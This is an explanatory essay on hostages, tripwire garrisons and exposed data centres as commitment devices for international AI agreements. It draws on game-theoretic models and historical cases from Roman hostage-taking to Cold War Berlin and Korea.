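# Tripwires, hostages and exposed assets as commitment devices in AI agreements

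## How exposing something of one's own can make a promise believable

A commitment device is an arrangement that a party makes in advance so that breaking its promise will harm it more. In one old kind, a state, company or person puts something it values where another party can take or destroy it if the promise fails. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts that Greek city-states in the fifth century BCE exchanged hostages during the Peloponnesian Wars, when oaths were sometimes not enough. Each side would kill the hostages it held if the other violated the peace. During the Cold War, the United States kept a militarily trivial garrison in West Berlin. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such a force could still deter an attack, because its soldiers' deaths would pull the rest of the country into the war. Since 2025, researchers have proposed exposing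 AI data centres and the chips inside them for similar purposes.

All these devices address what political scientists call the commitment problem, in which two parties would both gain from an agreement but each expects the other to break it once doing so is to its advantage. Inside a country, courts can often solve this problem by enforcing contracts. No court or police force can compel the United States or China, so a promise between them lasts only as long as each finds it worth keeping.

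### What a limit on AI would cover

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty that shows what the parties would be promising. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely.

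The draft limits training runs by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a run performs. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, would have exceeded it, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the restricted fields would include training methods that sharply cut the computation required, decentralised training and more efficient AI chips.

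The United States and China would make the promise first, and other states would join later. National laws would bind companies to it, and an agency in each country would enforce the research rules. A state that broke the agreement could face extra monitoring, have to surrender hardware, or face sanctions or, as a last resort, a cyber or military attack on the offending facility.

Governments are far from exposing anything of their own to back their AI agreements. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a new dialogue on superintelligence in which the two countries are to share testing methods and open a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, US Treasury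 secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Leaders can make such a statement easily, and how much they would lose by breaking it depends mostly on how much they mind the embarrassment.

### Why each side may cheat

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the temptation to cheat as a game in which two countries each choose whether to pause frontier AI development or advance. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 2.5. If both advance, each gets 1.0, because a race costs more and carries a higher risk of catastrophe. If one advances in secret while the other pauses, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

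Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other advances. So both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. The figures are illustrative, and Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control, but the argument depends only on the order of the figures.

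That order is open to dispute. A country well ahead in AI might expect its lead to become permanent and decisive, and so prefer the race to the pause. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the leader would have no incentive to join even a modest agreement to give warning of large training runs, though a laggard might welcome it. No commitment device helps in that case, because devices such as hostages and exposed assets can only hold parties to a bargain that both want.

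### Hostages, tripwires and exposed assets

The giver is the party that puts something at risk, and the holder is the party that can keep, seize or destroy it. In a treaty between equals, each side is usually both giver and holder.

A hostage is a person or an asset that a party hands over or pledges, and forfeits if it breaks its word. Hostages suit promises not to do something. For example, a state that has promised not to train AI models above a limit can agree to let the holder keep the hostage if it ever does.

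A tripwire is a small force or presence whose loss would press its owner to respond. It backs a promise to act, typically to defend an ally, and the possible attacker has to believe that promise. The garrison in Berlin could not stop a Soviet army, but it made it hard for an American president to stay out of a war.

An exposed asset is something its owner keeps and uses every day but another party can reach. It can back a promise to obey a limit or a promise to defend an ally. If a country builds a large data centre where a rival could switch it off, the data centre works as a hostage, because the country has something to lose by breaking a training limit. If the country builds it on a threatened ally's soil instead, the data centre works as a tripwire, because an invader would have to seize or wreck it, which gives the country a reason of its own to fight.

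In AI policy, "tripwire" has a second, unrelated meaning. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses it for a capability that triggers a need for stronger safeguards. Karnofsky's example is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do this, the developer must prevent users from eliciting such advice and must protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published similar frameworks. Such a tripwire signals when to apply a rule that the company may have set for itself. Whether the company will follow the rule is a separate commitment problem, because crossing the threshold destroys nothing the company owns and gives outsiders nothing to seize.

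### When keeping the promise pays

Whether exposure is enough to hold a giver to its word comes down to four quantities. Let G be the gain from breach, before any penalty. Let p be the chance that the holder detects the breach, q the chance that the holder, having detected it, carries out the forfeiture, and H the loss to the giver if that happens. A giver that breaks its promise collects G and loses H with probability p × q. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

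p × q × H ≥ G.

Suppose the giver would gain 100 by breaking the promise, the chance of detection is even (p = 0.5), and the holder would follow through four times in five (q = 0.8). The chance of losing the hostage is then 0.4, so the hostage must be worth at least 100 / 0.4 = 250 to the giver. If the holder is only half as likely to act, the minimum doubles to 500, and if the holder will never act, no hostage is large enough.

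The formula assumes that the giver is risk-neutral, meaning that it weighs gains and losses only by their averages. It also measures everything by the giver's own values and beliefs, so the hostage's market price and its worth to the holder don't matter. This makes H hard for others to judge, and a holder that overestimates how much the giver cares about the hostage will trust a promise it should not. The parties can't solve this just by adding collateral, because a valuable hostage tempts the holder to seize it even when the giver has kept its word.

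Gan's game fits the same inequality. A secret advance raises a country's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7. If the other country finds out in time and resumes its own programme, the cheat's payoff drops from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. With q equal to 1, the chance of detection therefore has to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent, to deter cheating. This requirement is surprisingly mild, although at that threshold a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

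Nobody in that game has posted a hostage, so the only penalty is the return of the race. A hostage becomes useful when detection is too unlikely for that penalty to be enough. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the total loss would have to be 3.5, so the giver would need to expose something worth a further 1.3 to it. At 10 per cent, the extra amount rises to 4.8, nearly twice what a country gets from cooperating. Exposed assets can therefore make up for somewhat weak inspection, but the value that must be exposed rises steeply as inspection gets worse.

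The value of p depends on verification, the methods by which parties check whether the others are keeping an agreement. Chip inventories, power readings, data-centre logs and inspectors all raise p, while other developments lower it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that the computation required for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would put violations within reach of more actors. Detection counts only if it is timely. Daley argues that a regime that finds a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The time available may also shrink. In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of an agreement, but only 5.74 months after two years, because both sides' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause. Even perfect inspection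 would not change q or H, because it cannot make a holder willing to act or give the cheat more to lose.

The holder must also be willing to act, and may hesitate because the evidence is ambiguous, because it fears retaliation, or because it wants to save what remains of the agreement. Gan can set q at 1 because the injured country does better by restarting its programme (1.0) than by waiting (0.6). If a renewed race were dangerous enough to reverse that ranking, the threat to restart would not be credible. MIRI's draft has an institutional difficulty, because its governing council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by unanimous consensus, so either could apparently block a joint finding against itself. The other would then have to act alone, which the draft permits when there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Daley proposes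 that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, with graduated steps such as closer inspection or suspended market access. A holder is probably more likely to take a small agreed step than a drastic one, though a small step also means a small H.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

Governments often try to prove good faith by spending money or making an effort. Whether this binds them depends on when they bear the loss. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to make a statement costly. A leader who ties hands loses something only by failing to follow through, for example when voters at home punish the failure. A leader who sinks costs takes the loss at the outset, for example by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens next.

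Suppose the gain from breach is again 100 and the cost is 250. If the giver has tied its hands, and the penalty is certain, breaking the promise yields 100 − 250 = −150 and keeping it yields 0, so the giver keeps it. If the giver has instead sunk the 250 beforehand, breaking yields −150 and keeping yields −250. Breach is still better by 100, as it would be if the giver had spent nothing, because the sunk cost is the same whether the giver keeps the promise or breaks it.

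Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this to a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. In their model, an aggressive government keeps the promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the value of dominance, which is the inequality above with p and q both equal to 1. They doubt that ordinary reputational penalties would be nearly large enough, partly because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had since made far more powerful.

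Sunk costs can still carry information. In Fearon's setting, a state that would not fight is less willing to pay for a mobilisation, so paying for one is some evidence of resolve. Patell and Guest argue that this inference fails for promises of restraint, because a government that secretly means to dominate its rivals has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked first. It will therefore spend as readily to look harmless.

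A posted hostage falls between Fearon's two categories, since the giver parts with something at once but can get it back. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added a category that fits it, "reducible" costs, which a party bears first and can offset later by doing what it said it would. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, whereas the other kinds helped only when they were high. An exposed asset that its owner keeps using is closer to tied hands, because the owner bears most of the cost only if it breaks the promise.

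A tripwire garrison ties a president's hands only through the public anger and lost reputation that would follow if its soldiers were killed and the president stayed out of the war. By the time the president has to decide, the money spent on the garrison and the soldiers' lives are already lost, and staying out will not recover either. The tripwire therefore does not commit the president to fight if the public would accept the deaths.

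Reiter doubts that governments tie their hands much. Being dragged into the wrong war is so dangerous, Reiter argues, that leaders prefer to sink costs and keep their options open, and every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough to let a signatory stay out. This is a serious objection to tripwires, but it applies less directly to promises of restraint. Reiter limits the claim to commitments to go to war and accepts that credibility may outweigh flexibility elsewhere. A state that exposed its data centres to back a training limit would instead risk losing them to a false alarm, or being stuck below the limit while some third country ignored it. Even MIRI's strict draft lets a signatory withdraw on twelve months' notice.

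## People given as hostages for treaties, from Rome to 1748

For more than two thousand years, European rulers backed their promises by handing over hostages, often their own children. Medieval hostages "were given, not taken", according to the summary of Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012).

One advantage of pledging a person instead of money is that the holder has less reason to keep the pledge. The economist David Friedman illustrates this in *The Hostage Problem* with a sale of rice. If the buyer leaves a cash deposit, the seller has a reason to keep the cash and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer leaves an eldest son instead, the seller gains almost nothing by keeping him, while the buyer still has a great deal to lose. Rulers had acted on this idea since antiquity, long before economists began to model it formally in 1983.

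### Choosing and keeping a hostage

Walker's *Hostages in Republican Rome* (1980) gives the fullest figures for the ancient world. Rome mostly took hostages from states it had beaten, and the recorded groups usually numbered between 20 and 600. Their size depended less on a state's population than on how many people ran it. One son might be enough to restrain a king, but an oligarchy had dozens of leading families, and in a democracy hardly any group of hostages could include someone close to everyone who mattered. Rome asked Antiochus III, whose kingdom covered much of the Near East, for only 20 hostages, but Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, took 700 from the small tribes of Dalmatia.

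Allen (2011), in *Hostages and Hostage-Taking in the Roman Empire*, describes hundreds of foreign hostages, typically adolescents, in Roman hands. Walker suggests that a leader's child made a better hostage than the leader. If Rome held the leader, a rival would take over at home and might not mind if the prisoner came to harm, whereas a leader whose child was held would stay in power and fear for the child.

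Some treaties set detailed terms for hostages. After Rome defeated Carthage in 201 BC, it required hostages aged between 14 and 30. In 189 BC, the Aetolian League, a federation in central Greece, had to supply 40 hostages for six years, the same period over which it was paying a war indemnity, and to replace any who died. The league's chief magistrates were exempt. Rome's treaty with King Antiochus required the hostages to be replaced every three years, except for the king's son, whom Rome kept.

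The giver had an incentive to send people it could spare, so Roman commanders approved the list or asked for individuals by name. Even so, Popaedius Silo, an Italian leader in the revolt against Rome around 90 BC, reportedly passed off slave children as his own. Augustus thought some northern tribes did not care enough about their men, so he tried asking for women. King John of England also worried that his barons would give him hostages of little value, as Bennett and Weikert (2016) note in *The State of Play*. In all three cases the holder could only guess at H, how much the giver valued the hostages.

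Hostages often lived comfortably. A foreign prince in Rome might grow up among senators' sons, and Strange History's *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (2012) compares such a boy to a foster child, who would ideally go home as a bridge between two peoples. But close ties to Rome could harm a hostage after his return. Demetrius, a son of Philip V of Macedon, reached Rome at about ten and stayed for six years. After he went home, Roman senators favoured him so openly that his brother accused him of treason and his father had him killed. Several Parthian princes who had spent years in Rome went back to rule but could not hold their thrones, because they had become strangers to their own subjects. A hostage who assimilates may make a useful friend for the holder, but probably restrains the people at home less.

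Hostages were due to go home once the side that gave them had met its obligations. Walker found no explicit record of such a routine return, presumably because ancient writers thought it too dull to mention. Nearly all the recorded releases were favours. Rome sent Demetrius of Macedon back early because his father had helped it in a war. The holder could also keep a hostage after the obligations had been met. Another Demetrius, a Syrian prince, told the Senate in 164 BC that it no longer had grounds to detain him. Syria had paid the last of its indemnity nine years before, but the senators thought he was more useful to them in Rome and refused to release him, and he eventually escaped.

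### What the holder could do after a breach

Roman holders had the legal right to execute hostages if the hostages' state broke its word. Their actual practice is harder to establish, because the sources give the hostages' fate in only three of the many revolts against Roman holders that Walker examined. In 152 BC a Roman commander imprisoned a hundred Iberian horsemen after their countrymen attacked his troops. Three years later Carthage defied Rome, which destroyed the city but kept 300 Carthaginian hostages in honourable custody for life. Only Sertorius, a Roman general fighting his own government in Spain, killed any of his hostages, who were sons of Iberian nobles he had gathered in a school. When their tribes deserted him in the late 70s BC, he killed some of the boys and sold others into slavery.

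According to Bennett and Weikert, medieval rulers had no settled standard for treating hostages, and violence against hostages was rare and carefully chosen. In the early eleventh century Cnut, the Danish king's son, disfigured English hostages, and the survivors were a lasting warning against breaking oaths.

A holder could carry out its threat to kill hostages only once, and doing so left their relatives with a grievance and no further reason for caution. In 212 BC hostages from Tarentum and Thurii, two Greek cities in southern Italy, fled from Rome. The Romans caught them, flogged them and threw them off the Tarpeian Rock, and their families were so angry that both cities went over to Hannibal. Detention was less frightening than execution, but it left the holder something to bargain with, so for most givers the realistic penalty for a breach was a long separation, perhaps with some chance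 of worse.

### The Caudine Forks, 321 BC

In Livy's *The History of Rome*, the Samnites, a people of the southern Apennines, trapped a Roman army in a valley called the Caudine Forks. Their commander, Gaius Pontius, consulted his elderly father, who advised him either to free every Roman, which would win Rome's friendship, or to kill every one, which would cripple Rome for generations. Pontius instead offered to free the army if Rome left Samnite territory, withdrew its colonists and made peace. The Roman officers swore to the terms, and 600 cavalrymen stayed behind as hostages, to be killed if Rome broke the agreement. The rest of the army, disarmed and half-naked, passed under a yoke in front of the jeering Samnites and went home.

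Spurius Postumius, one of the consuls who had sworn, then told the Senate that it owed the Samnites nothing. He argued that only the Roman people could bind Rome, and nobody had consulted them. He proposed that Rome hand over the officers who had given their word, himself included, and return to war. Pontius refused to take them, since this would have let Rome meet its obligation by giving up a few men of its own choosing. He said that if the Romans rejected the peace, they should put their legions back in the pass.

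Pontius had a point, but he had set the terms himself. He gave up a whole army, which one Roman officer called the city's only protection, in return for 600 hostages and a promise that Rome was to keep later. Once the soldiers were safe, Rome had all it wanted, and honouring the terms would have brought it only humiliation and lost territory. Promises made under duress often have this defect, because the danger that produced them ends before they fall due. Rome then had so much to gain from breaking its promise that the lives of 600 cavalrymen did not outweigh it. The hostages did affect how the Romans fought, though. When the consuls later stormed the Samnite camp near Luceria, where the hostages were held, they called off the slaughter for fear that the Samnites would take revenge on the prisoners. The Romans eventually captured the town and freed the hostages.

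Much of this may be invention. The western entrance to the valley usually identified as the Caudine Forks is more than a kilometre wide, so the Samnites could hardly have blocked it in the time available. Livy elsewhere implies that Rome kept the peace until 316 BC. The repudiation also looks suspiciously like an event of 137 BC, when the Senate rejected a treaty with the Spanish town of Numantia and sent the commander who had made it, stripped and bound, to the Numantines, who refused to take him. Livy's legal argument, that a formal treaty needed no hostages because its oath bound the whole nation, is doubtful too. Walker points out that Livy uses the same word for several agreements that did involve hostages. The story is better evidence of how Romans thought about forced promises than of what happened in 321 BC.

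### John Marshal's son, 1152

During the English civil war between King Stephen and the empress Matilda, Stephen besieged Newbury Castle, which a minor baron named John Marshal held for Matilda. As Friedman retells the episode, John asked for three days, promising to surrender if no relieving army came, and gave his young son William as a hostage. Stephen left, and John used the time to bring in supplies and soldiers. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William, who became one of the most powerful men in England and, in old age, regent for the child king Henry III.

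Friedman thinks the holder overestimated what the hostage was worth to the giver, and John's remark fits that reading. But John might have loved his son and still broken his word, if he correctly judged that Stephen was unlikely to kill the boy. Suppose John valued the castle at 100 and William at 900. If he put the chance of an execution at one in ten, his expected loss was 90, which was less than the value of the castle. A father who does not care about his son and a father who doubts the king will kill him behave the same way, and both have reason to make a remark like John's.

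Stephen's threat to kill William was weak because, once John had restocked the castle, carrying it out would have gained the king nothing. John might have surrendered the castle to a king known for carrying out such threats even when he gained nothing by it. The story comes from a verse biography that William's family commissioned after his death in 1219, so the dialogue, at least, deserves some scepticism.

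### The Treaty of Brétigny, 1360

The English captured King John II of France at the battle of Poitiers in 1356. Under the treaty agreed at Brétigny four years later, France was to pay a ransom of three million gold écus and give Edward III of England a greatly enlarged Aquitaine. Edward released John in October 1360 after receiving 400,000 écus. He took dozens of hostages as security for the rest, including two of John's sons, John's brother, and citizens of Paris and other large towns.

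France soon fell behind with the payments, and the princes grew tired of waiting. In 1363 Edward let them move to Calais, which the English held, and allowed them out for a few days at a time on their word of honour. John's second son, Louis of Anjou, went to see his wife and did not return. John then went back to England in January 1364, though no calculation about the ransom required him to, and died in London that April.

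Contemporaries admired this as chivalry, though John may also have hoped to negotiate better terms in person. Either way, he behaved as if breaking his word would lose him something he could not recover by staying in Paris, much as a leader with tied hands does in Fearon's account. His son Louis evidently did not feel bound in the same way. He had never owed the money himself, and a hostage, unlike a deposit of gold, can decide to leave. The longer the debt went unpaid, the more of the burden fell on people who had no power to pay it.

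Edward had little reason to harm the hostages, because live noblemen could bring him the cash and territory he wanted. Over the following years the leading hostages bought their way out, won release by other bargains or simply went home, so the penalty shrank while much of the debt was still outstanding. John's successor, Charles V, rebuilt his finances and army, and war resumed in 1369 with part of the ransom still unpaid. Edward still benefited from the arrangement, having received a large part of the money and held his new lands for most of a decade. By the fifteenth century, investors were buying claims on hostages. After Rouen surrendered to the English in 1419, Bennett and Weikert report, entrepreneurs traded in the men who stood surety for the town, and some lost money on them.

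### The Treaty of Madrid, 1526

The army of the emperor Charles V captured Francis I of France at the battle of Pavia in 1525. To secure his release, Francis signed a treaty at Madrid in January 1526, promising to hand over Burgundy, give up his claims in Italy and return to prison if he broke these promises. Shortly before signing, he had secretly declared before witnesses that he was acting under compulsion and that his promises were void.

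Charles wanted hostages and let France choose between sending the king's two eldest sons and sending the eldest with twelve of the country's leading men. Francis's mother, who was governing in his absence, sent the two boys, aged eight and six, to keep the men who would be needed if the war went on. In March 1526 the boys crossed the river on the Spanish border as their father crossed in the other direction. Charles's chancellor, Mercurino di Gattinara, refused to seal the treaty because he thought it unwise to free Francis before securing Burgundy.

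As Gattinara had predicted, Francis declined to ratify the treaty. He said that a coerced oath did not bind him and that the Burgundians did not wish to leave France, and within months he had joined an alliance against Charles. The princes remained in Spain for more than four years. Charles dismissed their French attendants and kept the boys in increasingly bleak conditions, but he did not threaten to kill them. Killing the heirs to the French throne would have disgraced him throughout Christian Europe and destroyed his best bargaining counter.

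The treaty had several weaknesses. Burgundy was a very large prize, and losing it would have brought the emperor's lands deep into France. Charles had also extracted the treaty from a prisoner, as the Samnites had at the Caudine Forks, and he freed Francis before receiving Burgundy. The hostages still secured money and part of the original promise. By the peace of Cambrai in 1529, Francis agreed to pay two million écus for the boys and again renounced his Italian claims, while Charles stopped insisting on Burgundy, the province he had wanted most. The princes came home in July 1530, after France had delivered 1.2 million écus in gold.

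### The Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle, 1748

The last well-known case in Europe was a small, successful one in the 1748 peace that ended the War of the Austrian Succession. Britain agreed to return Cape Breton, an island off the coast of Canada that colonial troops from New England had captured in 1745, along with its fortress of Louisbourg. France agreed to withdraw from the Low Countries and give back Madras in India. A French army could leave Flanders within weeks, but news and ships took months to cross the Atlantic, so France risked carrying out its side first and then waiting for Britain. The treaty therefore required Britain to send two persons of rank to France as hostages until news arrived that Cape Breton had been returned.

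The earl of Sussex and Lord Cathcart went to Paris as hostages, which many people in Britain found humiliating. They were free to go home once Britain returned Louisbourg in July 1749.

The promise held mainly because Britain had little to gain by breaking it. Keeping Louisbourg would have endangered the recovery of Madras and a peace that both governments needed. Nobody can have expected Louis XV to execute an earl if Britain kept Louisbourg, and a few extra months in Paris were a mild penalty. But the embarrassment of having two peers stranded abroad was perhaps enough to discourage delay, and the two sides could not easily dispute whether Louisbourg had been returned. In the inequality, G was low and p was close to one, so H could also be low.

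### How often the agreements held

Famous cases are a poor guide to the usual outcome, because chroniclers wrote more about betrayals than about uneventful peace. Walker counted 218 occasions in antiquity when one party took hostages, and found 35 later revolts, or 16.1 per cent. For Julius Caesar's campaigns in Gaul, where the record is much fuller, the share is about 27 per cent. So about three-quarters or more of the agreements seem to have had no recorded revolt.

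The hostages may not have prevented other revolts, since most givers had just lost a war and many would have stayed quiet anyway. There is no matching count of treaties without hostages, and some revolts must have gone unrecorded. The purpose of taking hostages also varied. Thijs (2016) argues in *Hostages of Rome* that the practice may have lasted for centuries without always securing treaties, partly because Roman generals displayed hostages as proof of their success.

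The behaviour of those who gave hostages is better evidence that the threat had some force. Before Samos defied Athens in 441 or 440 BC, it sent people to steal its hostages back from the island where the Athenians were keeping them. Iberian communities rose against Carthage in 217 and 209 BC only after Carthage no longer held their hostages. In 58 BC the Aedui, a Gallic people, complained to Caesar about neighbours who held their leaders' children as hostages. They did so through Diviciacus, the one leader who had not given up any of his children. The Veneti of Brittany arrested Roman officers in the hope of exchanging them for the hostages Caesar held. Walker found seven cases in which an ancient writer expressly said that fear for hostages had kept someone obedient.

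There is no comparable failure rate for the Middle Ages. The summary of Kosto's book states that violations were common and executions rare, and Strange History reports that Kosto found only about thirty cases in which holders killed their hostages. We cannot turn that figure into a probability without a reliable total of agreements and breaches. But if breaches were common and killings so few, q must usually have been low where the penalty was death. Medieval rulers who kept using hostages were probably relying on the pain and expense of detention and the shame of abandoning a relative.

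### Why the practice ended

The practice of giving hostages ended gradually, and one cause was a growing reluctance to punish people for what their governments had done. This reluctance already appears in Livy's history of Rome, where the general Scipio says he would take revenge on rebels and not on innocent hostages. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued in *The Law of Nations* that hostages pledged only their liberty and that the holder had no right to kill them. If everyone accepts that rule, the most that the side giving hostages can lose is their presence at home.

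Government also came to depend less on ruling families. A king who gave up his heir had a strong personal reason to keep a treaty, but a ministry answering to a parliament could replace any members it gave up and continue governing. Walker observed that hostages could hardly control ancient democracies, and this applies even more to a modern state. Rulers also had other ways to secure a promise. When English barons forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215, they set up a council of twenty-five to enforce it and, as Bennett and Weikert note, asked for no hostages. John soon went back on his word. In the nineteenth century, victors more often held land. Allied armies occupied part of France after 1815, and German troops did so again after 1871, leaving as France paid its indemnities.

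The word "hostage" came to mean someone seized by force. During the Second World War, German occupation forces rounded up civilians and shot them in reprisal for attacks by the resistance, and the Nuremberg tribunals later heard cases about these killings. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 banned hostage-taking in wars between states, and an article common to all four Geneva Conventions extended the ban to civil wars. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court lists hostage-taking as a war crime. Outside armed conflict, a United Nations convention of 1979 makes it an offence to seize or detain someone and threaten to kill, injure or keep holding them in order to compel a state or another party to act.

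These rules were written with kidnappers and occupying armies in mind, and a volunteer who goes abroad under a treaty may not count as a hostage on arrival. *The Giving of Hostages* (Smail, 2016) could therefore still discuss an exchange of people between the nuclear superpowers as a way to build trust. But if the volunteer's government broke the treaty, a holder that refused to let the volunteer leave until that government complied would be doing almost exactly what the 1979 convention forbids. If it let the volunteer leave, it would have no way to enforce the promise.

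## Small garrisons as tripwires in Berlin, Korea and after

After 1945, governments that put people at risk to back their promises mostly used soldiers. The United States had promised to defend allies overseas, but neither they nor the Soviet Union could be sure that it would. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling discussed the 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, in West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside East Germany. They had no hope of beating the Soviet army, but he wrote that they could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there".

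### How a garrison too small to win might deter

Schelling argued that American soldiers in West Berlin deterred a Soviet attack because the Soviet army could not take the city without killing them. Their deaths would make it very hard for a president to stand aside, because the country's honour and reputation would be at stake and the public might want revenge. Soviet leaders could foresee this, so they would expect an attack to lead to war with the United States instead of an easy local victory.

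A treaty alone gives less assurance than a garrison, since even the North Atlantic Treaty lets each member decide what help to send. Glenn Snyder, another early theorist of deterrence, wrote in 1961 that a tripwire would commit the United States to a European war more strongly than a contract could.

A little arithmetic shows when this could work. Suppose the territory is worth V to the attacker, which would lose L, and fail to keep the territory, if the defender intervened in force. Let r be the attacker's estimate of the chance of intervention. Attacking then yields (1 − r) × V − r × L on average, and stops being worthwhile once

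r ≥ V / (V + L).

If V is 100 and L is 400, the threshold is 20 per cent. A garrison that raises the attacker's estimate of the chance of intervention from 5 to 10 per cent does not prevent the attack, but one that raises it from 15 to 25 per cent does. If the war might turn nuclear and L is 9,900, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. This is probably why tripwires were so persuasive in Cold War Berlin, where even a slim chance of American intervention was frightening. When the worst outcome is a conventional war, a garrison has to raise the attacker's estimate much further.

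The political scientists Poast and Reiter argue in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (2021) that the later steps fail in practice, because deaths may not lead to intervention, and an attacker that expects intervention may still think it can win before it arrives.

### Berlin

According to Poast and Reiter, declassified records indicate that Moscow never intended to invade West Berlin, the most famous example of a successful tripwire, even in the crises of 1948–49 and 1958–61. Soviet and East German leaders talked about saving East Germany's economy, stopping its people from leaving and getting the West to recognise it as a state. In June 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said privately that it wasn't worth pushing the West to the wall. In military discussions in the summer of 1961, Warsaw Pact officials worried about what NATO might do to them.

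These records take away the best evidence that the garrison worked, but they don't prove it was useless. Governments seldom plan attacks they already consider far too dangerous, so the archives could look much the same whether the garrison was a very effective deterrent or the other side had no interest in attacking.

Soviet and East German leaders put pressure on the city in other ways. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin, and the Western powers had to supply it by air for almost a year. In August 1961 East Germany closed the border and began building the Wall. Schelling had thought West Berlin too small for the West to overlook even minor encroachments. But neither the blockade nor the Wall required attacking the garrison, so Western leaders had to decide whether to shoot first.

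Frederick, Watts and colleagues at RAND, a policy institute that does much of its work for the US military, give the troops more credit. In *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (2020), they conclude that American reinforcements in 1961, together with plans for a stronger force in Europe, helped convince Soviet leaders of US commitment and calm the crisis. They also see a danger in posting troops so close to an adversary. That October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall. Even on this account, Soviet leaders were impressed by the addition of new forces, so it is hard to say what the small standing garrison would have achieved alone.

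### Korea in 1949 and 1950

Korea is a better test, because Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, wanted to invade the South and needed Joseph Stalin's approval. When Kim raised the idea in March 1949, Stalin asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there might be as many as 20,000, and he put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused, partly because he thought the Americans would interfere.

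The United States then withdrew most of its troops. In September 1949 North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained, and by the following spring there were only a few hundred. American officials called the remaining force a "trip-wire". In April 1950 Kim went to Moscow and promised that the war would last only days. This time Stalin agreed, but he insisted on speed so that the Americans would have no time to organise a response. North Korea invaded on 25 June. Poast and Reiter note that when Stalin received early reports of American casualties, he pressed Kim to finish the conquest sooner.

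Between the two decisions, the Communists also won the civil war in China and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Stalin thought a Korean war might keep China from challenging him for leadership of the communist world. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, gave a speech that seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. Soviet and Chinese officials apparently dismissed it as a deception, though many people have blamed it for the invasion. The fall in troop numbers may have been neither necessary nor sufficient for the invasion, but Stalin repeatedly asked about them, which suggests they mattered to him.

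Admirers of Schelling could reasonably reply that Korea in 1950 was a poor example of a tripwire. The United States had not formally promised to defend the South, the two countries signed an alliance only in 1953, and the few hundred American advisers there were too small a force to count as a garrison. Still, President Truman sent air and naval forces within days of the invasion and ground troops within a week. An accurate forecast of this response should have deterred Stalin, but he approved the invasion because he expected the Americans to hesitate or arrive too late.

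### Taking territory before help arrives

Stalin was hoping for a fait accompli, a gain made so quickly that the other side must accept it or start a larger fight. Some attackers try this because they think the defender will tolerate a small loss. An attacker may also expect to be much harder to dislodge once it has fortified an island or a mountain range. Speed therefore lowers r, even if the attack kills every soldier in the garrison.

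Attackers often misjudge whether their opponents will fight a long war. Poast and Reiter point to Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990, which all wrongly expected their democratic opponents to prefer peace. All three lost the wars that followed. But a tripwire is meant to prevent war, so it has failed if the attacker goes to war, even if the attacker later loses.

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands also shows that an attacker can sometimes avoid killing the garrison. Britain had fewer than a hundred Royal Marines on the islands. The Argentine force had orders to avoid British casualties, and the marines in the capital surrendered within hours, after none of them had been killed. Britain had no deaths to avenge, but it still sent a fleet to recover the islands.

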